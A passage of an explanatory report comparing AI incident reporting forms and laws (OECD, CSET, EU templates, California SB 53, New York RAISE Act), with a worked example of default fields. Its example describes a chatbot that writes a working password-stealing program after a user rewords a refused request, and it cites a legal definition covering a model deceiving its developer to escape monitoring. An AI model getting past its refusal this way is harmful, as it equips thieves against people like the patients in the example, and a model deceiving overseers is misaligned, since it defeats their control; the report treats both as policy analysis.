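| Other information | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Technical fields were cut the most. Six of the 30 candidate fields about the data, the model and its task remain, and all six are optional.

A real case shows what the seven mandatory fields can hold. The OECD's article *From deepfake scams to biased AI* tells of a woman who gave 830,000 euros to scammers posing as Brad Pitt with deepfake videos and AI-generated images. Someone who had read about the case might fill in the form like this:

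| Mandatory field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Woman loses 830,000 euros to fake film star |
| Description | Scammers used AI-generated images and videos to win her trust, then asked for growing sums of money |
| How the AI system is related to the incident | Overreliance and intentional misuse |
| Information about the submitter | Researcher with no link to the victim or the developer |
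| Supporting material | A news article |
| Severity | Incident, or serious incident |
| Type of harm | Economic and psychological |

With enough reports like this, a government could count reported AI scams and see what kinds of harm they cause. It couldn't tell which AI tool the scammers used, who made it, when the scam began or in which country it happened, because the fields for all four are optional. So it couldn't warn the developer, compare products or track trends. It might also count the same victim twice if two people reported the scam. A submitter could put the missing facts in the description, but someone would have to extract them before software could use them.

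The OECD had a good reason not to require these facts from everyone: it wants anyone to be able to report an incident, and the victim of a scam rarely knows which image generator the criminals used. But a system's developer does know its name and version, and the form already records the submitter's relation to the incident, so a government could require those fields only from submitters who work for the developer. Perset and colleagues allow for this by letting other users of the framework make more fields mandatory.

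The submitter also chooses the severity. The options are "hazard", "serious hazard", "incident", "serious incident", "disaster" and "other". There is no option for harm that is not yet known. A submitter could type that under "other", but one in a hurry will probably guess. The list of harm types also lacks a "none" option, so a person reporting a hazard has to name a harm that could have happened. An analyst who counted every report marked "physical" would include events in which nobody got hurt.

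Six of the optional questions are checkboxes, including one for whether the incident is linked to the system's training data. An unticked box could mean "no", "don't know" or a skipped question, and software would store the same value for all three, so the default is in effect "no". For a victim or a journalist, the true answer would usually be "don't know". A menu with "yes", "no" and "don't know" would take no longer to fill in.

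### Other proposed forms

Dixon and Frase (2025) propose a longer list in *AI Incidents*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They drew on 12 AI databases and documents and on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) propose a 30-field database record with categories for networks such as telephone and power systems.

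| Information | OECD | Dixon and Frase | Agarwal and Nene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | One required menu | Seven separate factors and no overall rating | One field with four levels, from low to critical |
| Cause | A required menu for the AI system's role, with optional boxes for the data and the model | Technical causes and other causes, recorded separately | One field, with categories such as misconfiguration and human error |
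| System version | Optional | Expected in the attached technical documents | One field |
| Safeguards in place beforehand | No separate field | Included | No separate field |

Dixon and Frase divide severity into seven factors: how acute the harm was, whether it can be repaired, how many people it affected, whether it fell on some groups more than others, how long it lasted, how often it recurred, and whether people could challenge or avoid the system's output. The Brad Pitt scam harmed one person very badly, and the authorities might recover some of the money. A faulty hiring tool could do slight but permanent harm to thousands of people. Both might count as a "serious incident" on the OECD's menu, although they call for different responses.

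Separate factors preserve these differences, but a regulator can't tell from them which case to handle first. Dixon and Frase leave the overall rating for later work. Until someone writes a rule for combining the seven factors, each reader will have to weigh them, and two agencies could rank the same incidents differently.

Dixon and Frase's form also separates a *near miss* from a hazard. A self-driving car running a stop sign at an empty junction is a near miss, because only luck prevents harm. A developer that releases an untested system has created a hazard, but no event has occurred yet. The OECD's menu puts both under "hazard". Dixon and Frase would require companies to report near misses, which can reveal what prevented the harm, and would leave hazards to voluntary reports.

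They would make companies provide technical information by attaching a model card or system card and a datasheet describing the training data. This would give investigators details that rarely appear in the news. But if the rule accepted any card, a company could attach a page of placeholders.

### What existing databases record

Most public information about AI incidents comes from databases that volunteers and researchers compile from news reports. In September 2024 the AIID held 759 incidents and another collection, AIAAIC, held 1,009, according to Agarwal and Nene. Their proposal has 26 fields that don't concern the submitter, and they found seven of these in the AIID and 18 in AIAAIC. Neither database had a field for severity, cause or system version.

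That comparison is somewhat harsh on the AIID, because it covers only the basic record. Perset and colleagues note that annotators also describe AIID incidents using two more detailed lists, one with 70 criteria about harm and one with 18 criteria that include causes of failure. The database can therefore record causes, but neither publication gives the number of incidents annotated this way, so it is unclear how often a reader would find one.

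Dixon and Frase also found that the AIID, AIAAIC, the OECD's AIM and a database of AI vulnerabilities mostly record general facts, such as the names of systems and the organisations using them. Details of models, tests and training data were less common, and most of the initiatives they examined had no systematic way to grade severity. They give no percentages, so their findings don't show how scarce this information is. A researcher could measure this by counting empty fields in a few hundred randomly chosen records, with "unknown" as a separate category. For AIAAIC, this would require a paid membership, since only premium members can see its data on harm.

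A field can also be too narrow for the incidents it has to describe. AIM records severity, but its categories mostly concern physical harm. They include "hazard", "injury" and "death", none of which describes a woman's loss of 830,000 euros.

Totals from these databases depend on what their editors count as an AI incident. Agarwal and Nene object to AIAAIC listing smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, because no AI application caused it. They also doubt that a lawsuit over copyrighted training data fits the OECD's definition. But that definition covers environmental harm and breaches of intellectual property law, including those that the development or use of AI causes indirectly. Both cases arguably qualify, though the lawsuit does so only if its claims are true. If careful readers can disagree about such cases, one database could list many more incidents than another even when the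 actual danger is the same.

### Deaths filed under other categories

Evidence from medicine suggests how often reporters choose too mild a category. Manufacturers and hospitals that report a medical device problem to the FDA mark it as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death* (Lalani et al., 2021) compared that choice with the written description in the same report.

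Their software searched reports from 1991 to 2020 for terms associated with death and flagged about 290,000. Reporters had marked 52% of these as deaths. The researchers estimated that 23% of the others, or about 31,500 reports, also involved a patient who died. On those figures, reporters had put roughly one in six reports of a death in another category. The category matters because FDA staff must review every report marked as a death but not every report of a malfunction.

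Some reporters may have thought that the patient died of something unrelated to the device. They can't record this with a single category that combines what happened to the patient with what the device did. Two required questions, "Did the patient die?" and "Could the device have contributed?", would let a manufacturer answer "yes" and "we think not". Forms for AI incidents need the same separation, so that if a user of an AI companion dies, the developer can report the death at once, even if nobody yet knows whether the conversations contributed.

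Lalani and colleagues could find the misfiled deaths because the form included a description as well as a category. The OECD's form requires both, so an analyst could check AI incident reports the same way. This check would miss any report in which the submitter also left the death out of the description.

### Forms and duties in law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train. The text of its reporting section, which the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the state's form to include four items:

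- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a "critical safety incident"
- a short, plain description
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model

New York chose the same four items for its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers can already register and that in November the state announced a team to enforce the law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that deals with incident reporting.

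| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Severity field | Not among the four items | Not among the four items |
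| Updates | Developer may amend the report | Developer may amend the report |
| What the public sees | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 |

Neither list includes the model's name or version, although the agencies may add fields. California's portal is already open to developers and the public, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES).

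Both laws have a threshold instead of a severity menu, and the developer first judges whether an incident crosses it. New York's threshold is high. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts without harm only if a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

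A developer could therefore have its model stolen, report nothing and still comply with this part of the law, as long as nobody was hurt. "No critical safety incidents" in a yearly summary doesn't rule out such a theft. A large developer that fails to report an incident when required faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations.

New York's shorter deadline makes optional updates more of a problem. Three days after an attack, a company may know of only one injured person when there are ten. It can truthfully report one injury and never correct the number. California's 15 days allow more time to find out, but some facts will take longer.

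Reports from the public may have little influence on the yearly summaries. Both states must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's, and the summaries cover only incidents that officials have reviewed. The individual reports are exempt from public records laws, so outside readers will not be able to check a description against a category the way Lalani and colleagues did with medical devices.

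The European Union has two templates, one of which is for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. The European Commission asked for comments on a draft of this template in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to the law firm OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the draft has five sections, starting with administrative information and data about the system. The Commission's accompanying guidance (2025) is meant to match the OECD's framework where possible.

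Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Act lets a company send an incomplete first report and complete it later. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates for these rules as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in already regulated products. In August 2026 it still listed the incident guidance as a draft.

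The Commission published the other template, for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Its fields follow the EU's code of practice for these models. Companies that sign the code agree to send follow-up reports and to state which of the listed information they don't yet have, so they should explain any gaps in the first report. The Commission has also made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out. That removes one reason for companies to stay silent, though customers may still take a report as a sign of fault.

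### One incident on two forms

The chatbot company's engineer tested its model with 50 blunt requests and never reworded one that the model refused. Suppose that on 1 June, after the release, staff discover that a user reworded a refused request and that the chatbot then wrote a working program for stealing passwords. The company's logs contain the program but not what the user did with it. The company reports the incident on 4 June.

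On 24 June, a dental practice tells the police that someone has copied the records of 1,400 patients, and a security firm publishes the program the thief used. The same program appears in the company's logs, but nobody at the company has noticed.

The harm menu on Form A defaults to "No harm". Form B has no default, and anyone who chooses "Not yet known" must enter a follow-up date and the name of the person responsible.

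| Date | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | No harm | Not yet known; follow-up due 2 July |
| 24 June | No harm | Not yet known; follow-up due 2 July |
| 2 July, if the company follows up | No harm | Theft of 1,400 patients' records |
| 2 July, if it ignores the reminder | No harm | Not yet known; follow-up overdue |

On 4 June, the engineer could defend "No harm" as meaning that the company knew of none, but a reader would take it as a finding that there was none. By 24 June, it was false. Form A gives no one a reason to return to the report, whereas Form B's reminder prompts someone to search for the program and find the security firm's article.

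The difference grows when a regulator adds up many reports. Suppose 100 companies each report an incident. Twenty know at the time that their incident caused harm, and 80 don't know whether theirs did. Fifteen of those 80 incidents later turn out to have been harmful, so the true share is 35%. If nobody changes the default or updates a report, Form A gives 20%. Form B initially gives a range from 20% to 100%, which includes the true share but is too wide to be much use. If follow-ups then settle 60 of the 80 unknown cases and find harm in ten, the range narrows to between 30% and 50%.

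A company that expects bad news could also choose "Not yet known" and keep postponing the follow-up date. The form could require a reason for each postponement, and the regulator could publish the number of overdue follow-ups. An overdue entry should never change to "No harm" automatically. Form B also takes more work. At 15 minutes each, the 80 follow-ups would take 20 hours, mostly to confirm that no harm had occurred.

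A required field for the cause also needs a "not yet known" option, because companies often learn what happened long before they know why. Without it, companies would enter their first guesses, and they may prefer "user error" to "faulty model". Dixon and Frase want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, partly to uncover facts that the reporter couldn't have known.

### Whether longer forms reduce reporting

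Every added field takes time, and some people will give up before they finish. Dixon and Frase accept this and argue that simple, practical categories encourage people to report. They also warn that too many reports about general risks could overwhelm the system.

Whether an incident form should require the AI system's name depends on what the reports are for. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur. A short form attracts 500 reports, 100 of which name the system, while a longer form that requires the name attracts only 300. The short form is better for estimating how many incidents there are, but the longer form is better for finding a faulty product because it yields three times as many reports that name a system. These numbers are invented, but an agency could measure the real ones by giving visitors to its website one form or the other at random.

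The objection is much weaker for large developers. New York's penalties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can spare a few hours to describe a fatal event. It matters more for victims, volunteers and small firms, who can abandon the form. Dixon and Frase would give the public a shorter form that covers what happened, which system was involved and the circumstances. Wei and Heim note that the US reporting system for medicines already has different forms for different groups. CSET's *AI Incident Collection* recommends different deadlines and information for different types of event.

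A company can also fill in a long form in stages. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025), banks and other financial firms use a single template to report major computer incidents. They fill in some fields for the first notification and others for an intermediate and a final report. This keeps the first report short while still collecting the detail later, and an empty field can mean that its stage hasn't come yet.

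The chatbot company's software can fill in the model version and the time of the conversation from a log. A default answer of "No harm" would instead come from whoever designed the menu. With the logged fields filled in, the engineer would have to supply only a description, the harm so far and, if the harm is not yet known, a follow-up date and the name of the person responsible.
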